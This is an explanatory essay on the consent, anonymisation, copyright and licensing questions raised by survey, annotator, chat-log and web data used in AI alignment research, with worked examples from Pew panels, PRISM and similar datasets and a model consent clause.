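# Consent, anonymisation and licensing of the human and web data used in AI alignment research

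## What alignment research takes from people, and the questions this raises

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and converse. Alignment research tries to make these models act as they should and to find out whether they do. Researchers disagree about whether the standard should be the intentions of a model's users, public opinion or what is right. Whichever they choose, much of their data comes from people, including pollsters' interviews, paid workers' judgments on pairs of chatbot answers, and forum posts.

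Alignment data is data from or about people that researchers use to make a model behave as intended, or to test whether it does. Some writers use the term only for training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey of the field, applies it to the datasets that make a model more helpful and less harmful. The broader definition is more useful for deciding about permission, because a poll used only to test a model still has respondents, a publisher and terms of use.

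### Five kinds of data

Survey microdata is survey data with one row per respondent instead of totals or percentages. Its best-known use in this field is OpinionQA, a test that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from 15 polls by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023).

Annotators are paid workers or volunteers who write, rate or compare model responses. The groups can be small or demographically skewed. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for one safety dataset. They also report that more than 13,000 volunteers produced OpenAssistant Conversations, an open dataset, and that 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. Other projects, such as the University of Oxford's PRISM, set out to recruit a wider range of people.

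Chat logs record what people typed to a chatbot and how it replied. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on conversations with OpenAI's GPT models that users had shared. Logs can contain personal details about users, such as an illness or their employer, and about people who never used the chatbot, such as a sister the user quarrelled with.

Web text comes mostly from large crawls such as Common Crawl, which takes monthly snapshots of part of the open web. The people who wrote the text have no dealings with the researchers who use it, and Ziems and colleagues point out that many of them do not know their words are in a training set. Some widely used collections also contain email and IP addresses.

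Packaged fine-tuning corpora are datasets of instructions, answers or comparisons that one group assembles and others download. Sometimes people write the contents from scratch, as they did for Databricks, a software company, in its Dolly-15k dataset. Ziems and colleagues see ethical and scientific benefits in data gathered with explicit consent, credit and pay, but add that gathering data this way is not the norm because it takes so much labour. More often, compilers use templates to turn existing tests into instructions, or have another model generate the text. A corpus can therefore hold any of the other four kinds of data under a single licence, and researchers have begun to audit whether that licence is right.

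### How training and testing use them

Most models first learn language through pretraining on web text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model using a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the most common form, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and training changes the model's internal numbers to make that response more probable.

Training on human preferences starts with an annotator comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers train a second model on these comparisons to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model.

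The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. This standard form gives each response a single score for all annotators, so if half of them love an answer and half hate it, the answer gets a middling score that doesn't show the disagreement.

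Evaluation does not change the model. Researchers ask it questions, record its output and compare that with a reference, such as people's answers to a poll. The difference between evaluation and training matters to the people in the data because a model can memorise what it is trained on. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered individual training examples, including names and phone numbers, from a language model. Data used only for testing does not carry this risk. But compilers of fine-tuning corpora often take instructions from published tests, so a promise to use answers "only for evaluation" is only as reliable as the control someone keeps over the file.

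### Four questions about one survey answer

Anyone judging a use of alignment data has four things to find out:

- **Consent:** did the person agree to this use?
- **Identifiability:** can anyone work out who the person is?
- **Permission:** did the holder of the rights in the material allow the copying and the use?
- **Support:** does the data bear out the claim that the researchers make from it?

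People often confuse questions of consent, anonymisation and licensing. Justifying the use of a dataset by saying it is public and anonymised addresses, at most, whether the people in it can be identified. A file can be public without its owner's permission, and the people in it may have agreed to a different use.

An invented case shows where each question comes up. A polling organisation asks Ruth, a 71-year-old widow in a small US state, how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence. She picks "not too much".

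The first question is consent. The interviewer told Ruth that the organisation studies public opinion, and she agreed to that, but nobody mentioned language models. Testing a language model against her answer is secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one the organisation collected the data for. Whether her consent covers this depends on the wording she heard.

The organisation then prepares a file for researchers. It replaces Ruth's name with a code but keeps her age, state, marital status, religion and party, because the file would be of little use without them. These details are quasi-identifiers, meaning that none of them identifies her alone but together they may fit only one person in the state. Even if Ruth had agreed to every use of her answers, she could still be dismayed if a neighbour recognised her row in the file.

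Permission comes up when a researcher downloads the file. The organisation that wrote the questions set the terms of use, which may forbid sharing the data or using it commercially. Those terms bind the researcher even if Ruth consented and the codes hide her identity well. The organisation also cannot consent on Ruth's behalf by granting a generous licence.

Next the researcher calculates the spread of opinion from the rows, giving each respondent a weight to correct for the poll reaching too many people from some groups and too few from others. In a poll of 4,000 the average weight is 1/4,000, or 0.00025; Ruth's might be 0.0004, because few rural widows answered. The weights of everyone who chose "not too much" might add up to 22%. The researcher puts the same question to a model and finds that it gives that option a probability of 5%. Repeating the comparison over hundreds of questions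 and averaging the results gives a representativeness score between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the model's spread of answers matches the population's. So far Ruth's answer has been used only to measure the model. If the researcher then fine-tunes the model on the poll to raise its score, her answer becomes training data, and consent and permission both have to be checked again for the new use.

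Whether the evidence supports the claim becomes a question at publication. The paper might report a score of 0.83 and conclude that the model is aligned with Americans. Santurkar and colleagues, who devised a score of this kind, claim much less. They describe it as measuring one aspect of alignment, limit their findings to the United States, and warn that a closer match is not always desirable, for instance where a group holds racist views. Ruth's signature has no bearing on any of this, because the researcher's right to hold the data is independent of whether the measurement is sound and the claim justified.

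### The minimum of law

The main US rules on research with people are in the Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share and last revised substantially in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it works mainly through informed consent, the fair selection of subjects and review by institutional review boards, the committees that vet studies. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who knows what will happen to the data and what the risks are. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own study of chat logs may well fall outside it, though state or foreign law can still apply.

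Within that reach, the rules apply only if the research involves a "human subject". HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), which reproduces section 46.102 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains and uses information by intervening or interacting with that person, or handles identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows the person's identity or could readily establish it.

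Ruth is a human subject for the pollster who interviews her, if the poll falls under the rule. She is probably not one for the researcher who later downloads the coded file, provided that her identity is not readily ascertainable, because that researcher never interacts with her. Annotators are a harder case. Researchers do interact with them, but the information must also be *about* them. An annotator's verdict on whether a sum is correct is arguably about the sum, but their verdict on an answer about abortion, stored with their age and religion, is hard to see as anything but information about the annotator.

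The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines its scope by the data instead of the research. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It has no general exception for information that is already public, so a forum post under a real name is personal data in Europe, though it would hardly count as private under the American definition. Data is pseudonymised when names are replaced with codes, and the European Commission's *Data protection explained* treats it as personal for as long as someone could use it to re-identify a person. Only irreversibly anonymised data is excluded. Under the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *What are "personal data" and when are they "processed"?*, the test for whether a person is identifiable takes into account every method and piece of information that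 the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a lawful basis, and consent is only one of six. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not override. A dataset can therefore be lawful without consent forms, and researchers who do obtain consent must still collect no more data than necessary and keep it secure. Opinion research faces a further restriction, because political opinions and religious beliefs belong to the special categories of data that the GDPR forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public.

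The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they process personal data. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Parts of this may change. In October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on a reform package, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the states would keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and clarify the lawful ground for using personal data to train AI. Talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

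Copyright and contract protect the material, regardless of whom it is about. The U.S. Copyright Office describes copyright as giving the author of an original work exclusive rights to copy, distribute and adapt it, and to license others to do so on stated terms. It does not cover ideas. The Office's *What is Copyright?* explains that copyright exists as soon as the author fixes the work, although the owner of a US work must seek registration before suing. Ruth's tick in a box is unlikely to count as a work of authorship, but the author of a long forum post normally holds copyright in it without applying for it.

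A contract binds people because they accepted it, and it can restrict material that copyright leaves free. In *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about a database sold on disc, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that licence terms packed inside the box are enforceable unless they are objectionable under contract law in general. The court called copyright "a right against the world" and said that contracts mostly affect only the parties to them. The legal scholar Thomas Field accepts part of the result but finds that distinction weak when every possible buyer has to take the same contract. The distinction still matters in practice, because a colleague who receives a stray copy of a survey may never have agreed to the terms that a researcher accepted by clicking "I agree" before downloading it, though copyright can bind them both.

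### Legal permission and ethical permission

Suppose bereaved parents write on an open forum under invented names, and the site's licence lets anyone reuse the posts. A US researcher fine-tunes a model on them so that it sounds consoling. The posts are not private information under the Common Rule, so the rule doesn't require anyone's consent, and the licence permits the reuse under copyright law. Many of the parents might still feel wronged, since they were writing to one another. The EU reform has drawn a similar complaint. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the member states' position "digital expropriation", although the reform is meant to make certain uses clearly lawful.

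Consent can also be ethically sound but legally inadequate. For example, a volunteer in Germany might be told exactly what a study will do with her religious views, think it over for a week and agree enthusiastically by telephone. But if the researcher keeps no record of the consent, it may fall short of the GDPR, which requires anyone who relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it.

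## Getting consent from people recruited to answer or rate

Unlike researchers who reuse an old poll, those who recruit people themselves can ask for exactly the permission they need. The law sets a minimum for what they must ask, but that minimum has some odd gaps for alignment research.

### What a consent form must contain

Under the Common Rule, researchers must obtain consent before they involve a human subject, give the person a chance to think it over, and minimise coercion and undue influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in section 46.116, also requires plain language and a short opening summary of the main reasons for and against taking part. No form may ask people to waive their legal rights. For an annotation study, the contents that matter most are:

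- a statement that the study is research, with its purposes, its length and what the person will do
- foreseeable risks and discomforts, and any expected benefits
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential
- whom to contact with questions
- a statement that taking part is voluntary, and that the person can stop at any time without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to
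- what may happen to the data in future, if the study collects identifiable private information

The last item must be one of two statements. The first is that researchers might remove identifiers and then reuse the data for research, or pass it to others for research, without asking again. The second is that they will never reuse the data or pass it on for research, even with identifiers removed, which rules out publishing the dataset for other researchers.

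Most dataset builders will want the permissive statement, which can be very vague and need not mention AI, companies or model training. The rule's provision on telling people about commercial profit covers only biospecimens, such as blood and tissue. A form can therefore meet every federal requirement without telling an annotator that a company may train a product on her ratings. The Congressional Research Service raises for policymakers the related question of whether the rule protects people enough when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI.

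The same section of the rule contains a better model, "broad consent", which researchers can choose to seek for storing identifiable information and reusing it in later studies. They must describe the types of future research well enough that a reasonable person would expect what is later done, and name the kinds of institution that might do it. If they will not give participants details of each later study, they must also warn participants that they might have refused some of those studies. If someone refuses broad consent, a review board cannot later waive consent for reusing that person's identifiable data.

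Many surveys are exempt from these requirements under section 46.104(d)(2), which covers research that consists only of tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour, if it meets one of three conditions. The first is that the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the people. The second is that disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither is met, the research can still qualify if a review board checks the privacy safeguards in a limited review. A pollster who records Ruth's views on guns without her name probably qualifies, in which case federal rules don't require a consent form.

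Rating chatbot answers fits the exemption less well, since annotators react to material that researchers give them. Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance, such as having them play an online game. It does not apply if the researcher has reason to think people will find the task offensive or embarrassing, which probably excludes paying people to provoke a chatbot into abusive replies and then grade them. A board can also waive consent for minimal-risk research that could not practicably be done otherwise, but researchers who already send their annotators instructions will find it hard to argue that they could not also ask for consent.

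Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it through a statement or a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company that wants ratings from its own employees will struggle to show that they agreed freely.

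Consent to take part in a study can also be separate from the legal ground for handling participants' data. A public university may ask for consent because its ethics committee requires it, but use its public task as the legal ground for handling the data. The GDPR requires researchers to tell participants which ground they rely on, because participants' rights depend on it.

### Ratings can be sensitive data

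The GDPR bans processing special categories of personal data, including data on ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation, politics and religion, unless an exception applies. For recruited participants, the obvious exception is explicit consent, meaning an express statement about that kind of data, made, for example, by ticking a separate box. EU or national law may also permit research use with safeguards.

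Information can be sensitive even if it reveals a belief only indirectly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner fell under the stricter rules, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it.

The same reasoning could apply to ratings. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers the support of the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. An annotator who prefers the first gives a hint about her religion, and twenty such choices under one ID would be much stronger evidence of it.

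Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Many annotators rated large numbers of conversations, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice.

Its design addresses a weakness in earlier data. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models' answers to everyday questions in English matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. If all the candidate answers are secular, the ratings can't show that some people wanted a religious one. So the researchers had a model write four answers at once and told it to represent diverse values.

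This remedy reduces the annotators' privacy, because choosing among deliberately different values reveals much more about a person than choosing among four similar answers. The better such a dataset captures disagreement, the closer it comes to being a record of religious and political belief, and the GDPR protects the annotators in France and Italy. Annotators would not learn that their choices can reveal these beliefs from a form that asks only for permission to collect "feedback on chatbot responses".

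### Whether annotators are human subjects at all

The American requirements apply only if annotators are human subjects, and researchers disagree about when they are. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Boaz Shmueli and colleagues argue that the Common Rule was written without online crowdsourcing in mind, and that language researchers have mostly treated the ethics of crowdwork as a question of wages. They describe how labelling, evaluating and writing text can each harm workers. They advise assessing every task against the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of research ethics that the Common Rule is based on.

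Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London take a narrower legal approach in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). They argue that whether crowdworkers are human subjects depends on the legal definition's requirement that the information be about the worker. This requirement can be hard to apply because the same person may both check sums and judge answers about abortion, and machine learning researchers often choose their question after collecting the data.

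This opens a loophole. Suppose a laboratory pays people to rate answers, decides that the ratings are about the answers, and skips ethics review. It publishes the ratings with coded IDs and the raters' ages and religions. A second team downloads the file and studies how religion affects people's ratings. That study is plainly about people, but the team is in the same position as the researcher who downloads Ruth's coded file, so it has no human subjects either. Together, the two teams have done research on people that no ethics board has reviewed.

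Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the law, but the loophole they describe is a good reason to follow Shmueli's more cautious practice. Researchers can ask a review board to decide before collection starts, and can describe every analysis the published columns would allow, including those they don't plan to do. If the file will include annotators' religion or politics alongside their ratings, it is hard to see why anyone would collect those columns except to learn about the annotators.

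### What PRISM's participants agreed to

PRISM is unusually well documented, so readers can compare what its participants read with what later users may do with the data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They all completed a survey on topics including age, ethnicity, religion and education, and described their values in their own words.

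Of these, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations, two about their values, two on something controversial and two on anything they liked. The data contain people's views on abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and a coded ID links each conversation to a detailed profile of the participant. These annotators are human subjects by any definition, and an Oxford ethics committee approved the study.

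The consent form does most things well. It explains what a language model is, describes both stages of the task and warns that models may produce biased or harmful text. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" to demographic questions. The form told them that a number would replace their name, that the researchers would release the coded data publicly, and that they could withdraw their data by email within 14 days of submitting it. It also explains how to complain to the university.

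The consent form is weakest in explaining how the data would be used. Participants read that their data would serve "research purposes" and would be released publicly for "future research". But the terms that Kirk and colleagues attached to the published dataset also let people use it to develop AI, including large language models. Some participants might have guessed from the form's title, "Your Feedback on AI Language Models", that feedback improves products, but informed consent shouldn't depend on participants guessing this.

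The list of risks is also too short, because it covers what the models might write but not the chance that someone might recognise a participant. Kirk and colleagues assured people that nobody would disclose their identity at any point, yet their paper acknowledges that a risk of deanonymisation remains. They used software to search the text for personal information, checked by hand all 167 passages by participants that it flagged, and found no personal information in them. However, the software looks for phone numbers and email addresses, so it would miss a participant who named her village and her job.

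In the published files, participants' text is under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The models' responses are under a non-commercial version of that licence, and anyone using them must also obey the terms of each model's provider. The providers therefore have tighter protection than the participants. In practice, the restrictions on the responses may also protect participants a little, because a rating is of little use for training without the response it refers to. It is unclear how the researchers acquired the right to license participants' writing. The consent form has no clause on copyright, although Prolific's own terms might supply one.

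The task took 70 minutes on average, somewhat longer than the 55 to 65 minutes on the form. Participants earned £9 an hour, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a fair living wage. That description is generous, because the UK's legal minimum for workers aged 23 and over was £10.42 at the time, though minimum-wage law does not ordinarily cover people who take part in online studies. Anyone who stopped partway through a stage was not paid for that stage. Paying only for finished work is common and discourages careless answers, but it puts pressure on a person who becomes upset in the fifth of six conversations to continue.

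### Asking again later

PRISM's participants decided before they had typed a word. Two projects from 2026 also asked people afterwards, when they knew what they had given.

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo recorded the choices of 601 US residents in gambling, learning and bargaining games to train a model that predicts how a particular person will behave. They obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and paid participants an average of about £8.19 an hour. Before publishing the dataset, they gave everyone a chance to opt out, and ten did.

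Ten of the 601 people opted out, which is under 2%, so the project lost very little public data by offering the choice. This doesn't show that the other 591 actively wanted publication, because an opt-out counts everyone who ignores the message as willing. Asano and colleagues removed the ten from the public file but ran their own experiments on the full sample, so opting out at that point did not keep a person's data out of the researchers' model.

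Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, go further and ask for consent event by event. Their browser extension, BITE, detects when someone consults a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, and prompts them for a rating. It stores the sites the person visits, with times and page titles, on the person's own computer. If a related email appears later, such as a hotel booking, BITE requests a second rating and permission to share the browsing history between the two events. It shows the exact period, and the person can refuse.

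Asking at that moment lets people judge a specific request. Someone who would never share two weeks of browsing might share an afternoon spent comparing hotels. Asking then also produces better data about preferences, because participants often changed their ratings after acting on the advice. When they revised their trust in an answer, they lowered it in 32 of 40 cases.

The evidence on consent itself is limited. Eight people, most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. All of them used chatbots at least several times a week. Most were comfortable with the procedure, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that people share more willingly when they understand the purpose, but their study had no comparison group that gave consent once at the start.

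The event-by-event requests also cover only the browsing history. The ordinary consent form, which participants reviewed before installing the extension, covers the chats. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the model that sorts those chats by topic as both on-device and running in the backend. It has 70 billion parameters, too many for most laptops, so an ethics committee would want to know whose machine processes the conversations.

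### Why withdrawal stops working

Withdrawing a participant's data is simple while one team holds it in one file, but the team needs a key that links codes to people to know which rows to delete. Destroying the key protects participants from exposure but also means they can no longer withdraw their data.

Removing a participant's data is harder once the dataset has been published. Kirk and colleagues promise to do so within 30 days of verifying who is asking, well beyond the 14-day limit on the consent form. They can delete the data from their own copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data, but not from copies that other people have downloaded, and a Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. They also say they will make no further updates to the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to delete entries from it.

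A person's ratings can't be deleted from a trained model the way a row can be deleted from a dataset, because training on them slightly changes an enormous number of internal values that everyone else's data also changes. In RLHF, the ratings train a scoring model, which is then used to train the chatbot, whose answers may be used to train other chatbots. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but this rule does not settle what must happen to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

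Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that a training procedure *A* produces from data *D*. Under the strict standard, removing a person's data *x* should give a model that is statistically indistinguishable from *A*(*D* without *x*). Retraining from scratch without *x* meets this standard, but for a large model it is usually far too expensive to do just to remove one person's data.

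In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed when someone withdraws. They divide the data into portions, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions, so only the model trained on that person's data needs retraining. If the 1,396 PRISM participants who had conversations were divided into 20 portions, each would hold about 70 people, and one withdrawal would mean redoing a twentieth of the work. The benefit shrinks quickly as more people withdraw, because ten withdrawals at random would affect about eight of the 20 portions. Combining predictions also works better for programs that sort things into categories than for chatbots that write long answers.

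A more practical option for fine-tuning is to leave the general model unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, on participants' data. The developer can then delete the adapter and train a new one without the person's data. This meets the strict standard as long as the data never entered the general model by another route.

Most unlearning methods for large language models are approximate. They train the model further to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other text so that it keeps its abilities. Passing a test shows that the model no longer reproduces the material under that test, but not that the material's influence has gone. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten their target material and compressed them by storing each internal value less precisely,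 a routine way to save memory. For methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the share of "forgotten" knowledge that remained rose from an average of 21% to 83% after compression. A researcher who promises participants to honour a late withdrawal through unlearning is promising too much, unless the training was set up for it from the start.

### A consent clause for model training

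Here is an invented clause of a familiar kind:

> We will use your anonymised responses for research purposes and may share them with other researchers. You can withdraw at any time.

Almost every phrase is vague or inaccurate. The responses are coded, so under European law they are pseudonymised and still personal data. "Research purposes" does not mention training or commercial products. "Other researchers" could mean anyone with an internet connection, and "at any time" is no longer true once the data are published.

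A corrected version might read as follows, as part of a longer form that gives the researchers' names, the legal basis, the pay and the risks of the task.

> We will use your ratings, your messages and your answers about yourself to test AI chatbots. You can also let us train our own chatbots on them, or publish them online. If we publish them, universities and companies anywhere may use them to train AI systems, including products they sell. You will not receive a share of any profit.
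>
> We will replace your name with a code. Someone who knows you might still recognise you from your details or from what you write, and an AI system trained on your messages might repeat parts of them. Your choices may also show what you believe about religion or politics.
>
> Until 28 February 2027 you can withdraw through the link in your confirmation message, without giving a reason, and we will delete your data. We will not train on it or publish it before then. If you withdraw later, we will delete our own copies and retrain our own chatbots without your data, but we cannot recall copies other people have made or change systems they have trained.
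>
> Please tick each statement you agree with. You only need to tick A to take part, and your pay does not depend on the others.
>
> ☐ A. You may use my data to test chatbots.
>
> ☐ B. You may use what my data shows about my religion and political opinions, for the purposes I tick here. (If you leave this blank, we will skip those questions and topics.)
>
> ☐ C. You may train your own chatbots on my data.
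>
> ☐ D. You may publish my data for anyone to use, including to train AI systems.

Box D combines publication with training by others because the researchers cannot control how people use a public file. Box C is honest only if they can realistically retrain the model, for instance because they keep what it learns in an adapter. They also have to keep the key to the codes for as long as they offer deletion, and leave the data of anyone who did not tick Box D out of the published file. Many participants will have forgotten what they typed by the week before the deadline, so the researchers could remind them then with one message through the recruitment platform.

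## Reusing an opinion survey taken for another purpose

A researcher who downloads an old poll cannot add model training to the consent form its respondents agreed to years ago, and the archive that holds the file has its own conditions. To find out what the respondents and the archive allowed, the researcher has to read the privacy notices and questionnaires written for respondents and the terms of use written for researchers.

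Much of the opinion data in alignment research comes from two survey programmes. Pew Research Center invites the randomly selected US adults on its American Trends Panel to take one or two surveys a month for a small payment. The World Values Survey, a network of academic teams, has interviewed people in waves since 1981, in more than 120 societies.

### What Pew told its panel members

Under Pew Research Center's *Terms and Conditions for participation in the American Trends Panel*, participants consent to Pew handling their information as described in its privacy statement, which in effect serves as the consent form.

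Pew Research Center's *Privacy Statement for American Trends Panel Members* (2024) allows Pew to share members' demographic information and survey responses with third parties, or release them publicly, "in a de-identified, anonymous form", and doesn't limit the purpose of that release. Another sentence seems to rule out commercial AI, because Pew promises to use members' personal details and demographic data "solely" to run the panel "for non-profit research purposes". But that promise covers details such as name, address, age and income, while Pew defines survey responses as a separate category. It also restricts only what Pew does, and leaves open what other people do with a file that Pew has released. A member who read both passages would know that strangers might obtain her answers, but would have no reason to think they had to be non-profit.

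Panel members can only have agreed to the statement in force when they answered. SubPOP, a dataset for training models to predict opinion, uses polls from waves 61 to 132 of the panel. Those waves ran between February 2020 and August 2023, before the 2024 statement (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Datasets*). Unless Pew issued another version in between, most of them fall under the statement that took effect in March 2020 (Pew Research Center, 2020). In that statement, Pew applied the word "solely" only to Ipsos, the contractor that ran the panel at the time, and wrote only that Pew itself may use the information in its research. The clause on public release is almost the same in both statements. Pew asked OpinionQA's questions about guns in April 2017, before either statement took effect.

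The broadest promise to panel members accompanied a question about their date of birth. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) reports that members were assured their answer, like everything else they provide, "will only be used for research-related purposes". This covers opinions as well as demographic details, and the wording doesn't limit the promise to Pew's own uses. A university's study of chatbots is research-related, and a company's study may be too, but a chatbot that the company sells is much harder to describe as a research-related purpose. The assurance therefore gives better support than the privacy statement to the argument that commercial training breaks a promise to the panel.

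Most members probably read neither document closely. They are more likely to have seen the questions and answers on Pew Research Center's page *About the American Trends Panel* (2014, revised 2025). Pew explains there that leaders, students, journalists and local groups use the summarised results. One question is whether people will see a member's answers. Pew replies that it collects answers from thousands of people and summarises them, and that only a few members of the research team will ever know who said what. That may well be true, but the page does not mention that Pew also publishes files with one row per member, and a reader could easily conclude that only totals ever leave the organisation.

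None of these documents mentions artificial intelligence, so any argument about it has to rest on general words such as "research" and "anonymous". Leaving the panel doesn't help a member who objects, either. Pew aims to process a departure within 60 business days, and members can ask it to stop using their personal information. But Pew's definition of personal information excludes demographic details without a name or other identifying information, and the request does not affect data that researchers have already downloaded.

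### What the archives let researchers do

Pew Research Center releases most of its datasets for free after removing information that could identify respondents. It never releases some surveys of small populations, such as foreign policy experts. Researchers must open a free account and agree to terms before downloading a file.

An older version of those terms barred users from passing any data to anyone else, in whole or in part, apart from limited portions in scholarly work or news reporting. This caused trouble for researchers who wanted others to be able to check their results. For most Pew surveys, the ban no longer applies in that form. Pew Research Center's *Terms of Use* (2018) allow users to copy and modify survey data and to publish excerpts, but not all or nearly all of a dataset. Users must also credit Pew, add a disclaimer, avoid implying that Pew endorses anything, and make no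 attempt to identify respondents. The section on datasets does not ban commercial use or mention AI. The permission is non-sublicensable, so someone who builds a new dataset from Pew's cannot offer a Creative Commons licence to Pew's share of it.

These permissions do not cover the American Trends Panel, which Pew expressly places under separate terms. To download Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 82*, a February 2021 poll, users must log in and accept the "ATP Legal Terms and Conditions". Those terms determine whether the old ban on sharing still applies to the panel and whether Pew has added a rule about AI. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the public terms of use in defence of OpinionQA or SubPOP. A researcher should save a dated copy of the panel terms when downloading the data, and a reviewer can reasonably ask to see it.

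The World Values Survey is more open to researchers than to businesses. For its combined file covering 1981 to 2008, the World Values Survey (2013) required users to have a non-profit purpose, not redistribute the data files, and cite the survey correctly. The catalogue record for the newer file, which runs to 2022, rules out commercial use and lists education, research and academic publications among the free uses. It does not mention redistribution, but this is weak grounds for republishing the file, since permission to use data for research does not normally include permission to share copies. Conditions can also differ between releases, so the terms that apply are those attached to the exact file and version in use.

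The limit applies to the purpose of the work, not the kind of organisation doing it. If a company's researchers test a chatbot against the survey and publish the results, they can argue that this is research. If the company uses the same answers to fine-tune a chatbot it sells, it needs permission. It is less clear whether "non-commercial purposes" covers a company running the test privately to decide which version to sell, or a university training a model on the answers and releasing it under a licence that lets businesses use it. In either case, the researcher has to ask the survey's association.

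### What survey-based AI datasets pass on

Many alignment researchers never visit the archive, because somebody has already turned the survey into an AI dataset. What they receive, and whose terms still apply to it, depends on how much of the original file the builders passed on. Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA with respondents' individual answers. For SubPOP, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*) instead calculated how each group answered each question and released the resulting percentages. Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did the same by country for GlobalOpinionQA in 2023.

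Two other datasets, WorldValuesBench (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) and AlignSurvey (Chenxi Lin and colleagues, 2025), work with individual records. In AlignSurvey, a benchmark, Lin and colleagues try to reproduce the whole process of a social survey with language models, from interviews to questionnaires.

| Dataset | Surveys it draws on | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 15 American Trends Panel polls | One respondent's answers, demographic details and weight |
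| SubPOP | American Trends Panel; General Social Survey | The spread of one group's answers to one question |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Pew's global surveys; World Values Survey | The spread of each country's answers to one question |
| WorldValuesBench | World Values Survey, wave 7 | One participant's answer to one question, with demographic details |
| AlignSurvey | Surveys from several countries | One person's survey record, or an interview dialogue |

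WorldValuesBench turns the survey answers of 93,278 participants into 21.5 million examples, about 230 per person. Each example combines a survey question, the participant's answer, and details about the participant drawn from 42 demographic questions. Zhao and colleagues call the result a benchmark, meaning a standard test, but they set aside 70% of the participants for training. Their ethics section covers sampling bias, stereotyping and the danger of treating one participant as typical of a group. It refers readers to the survey's website for how the data were collected, and does not discuss consent or the survey's conditions of use.

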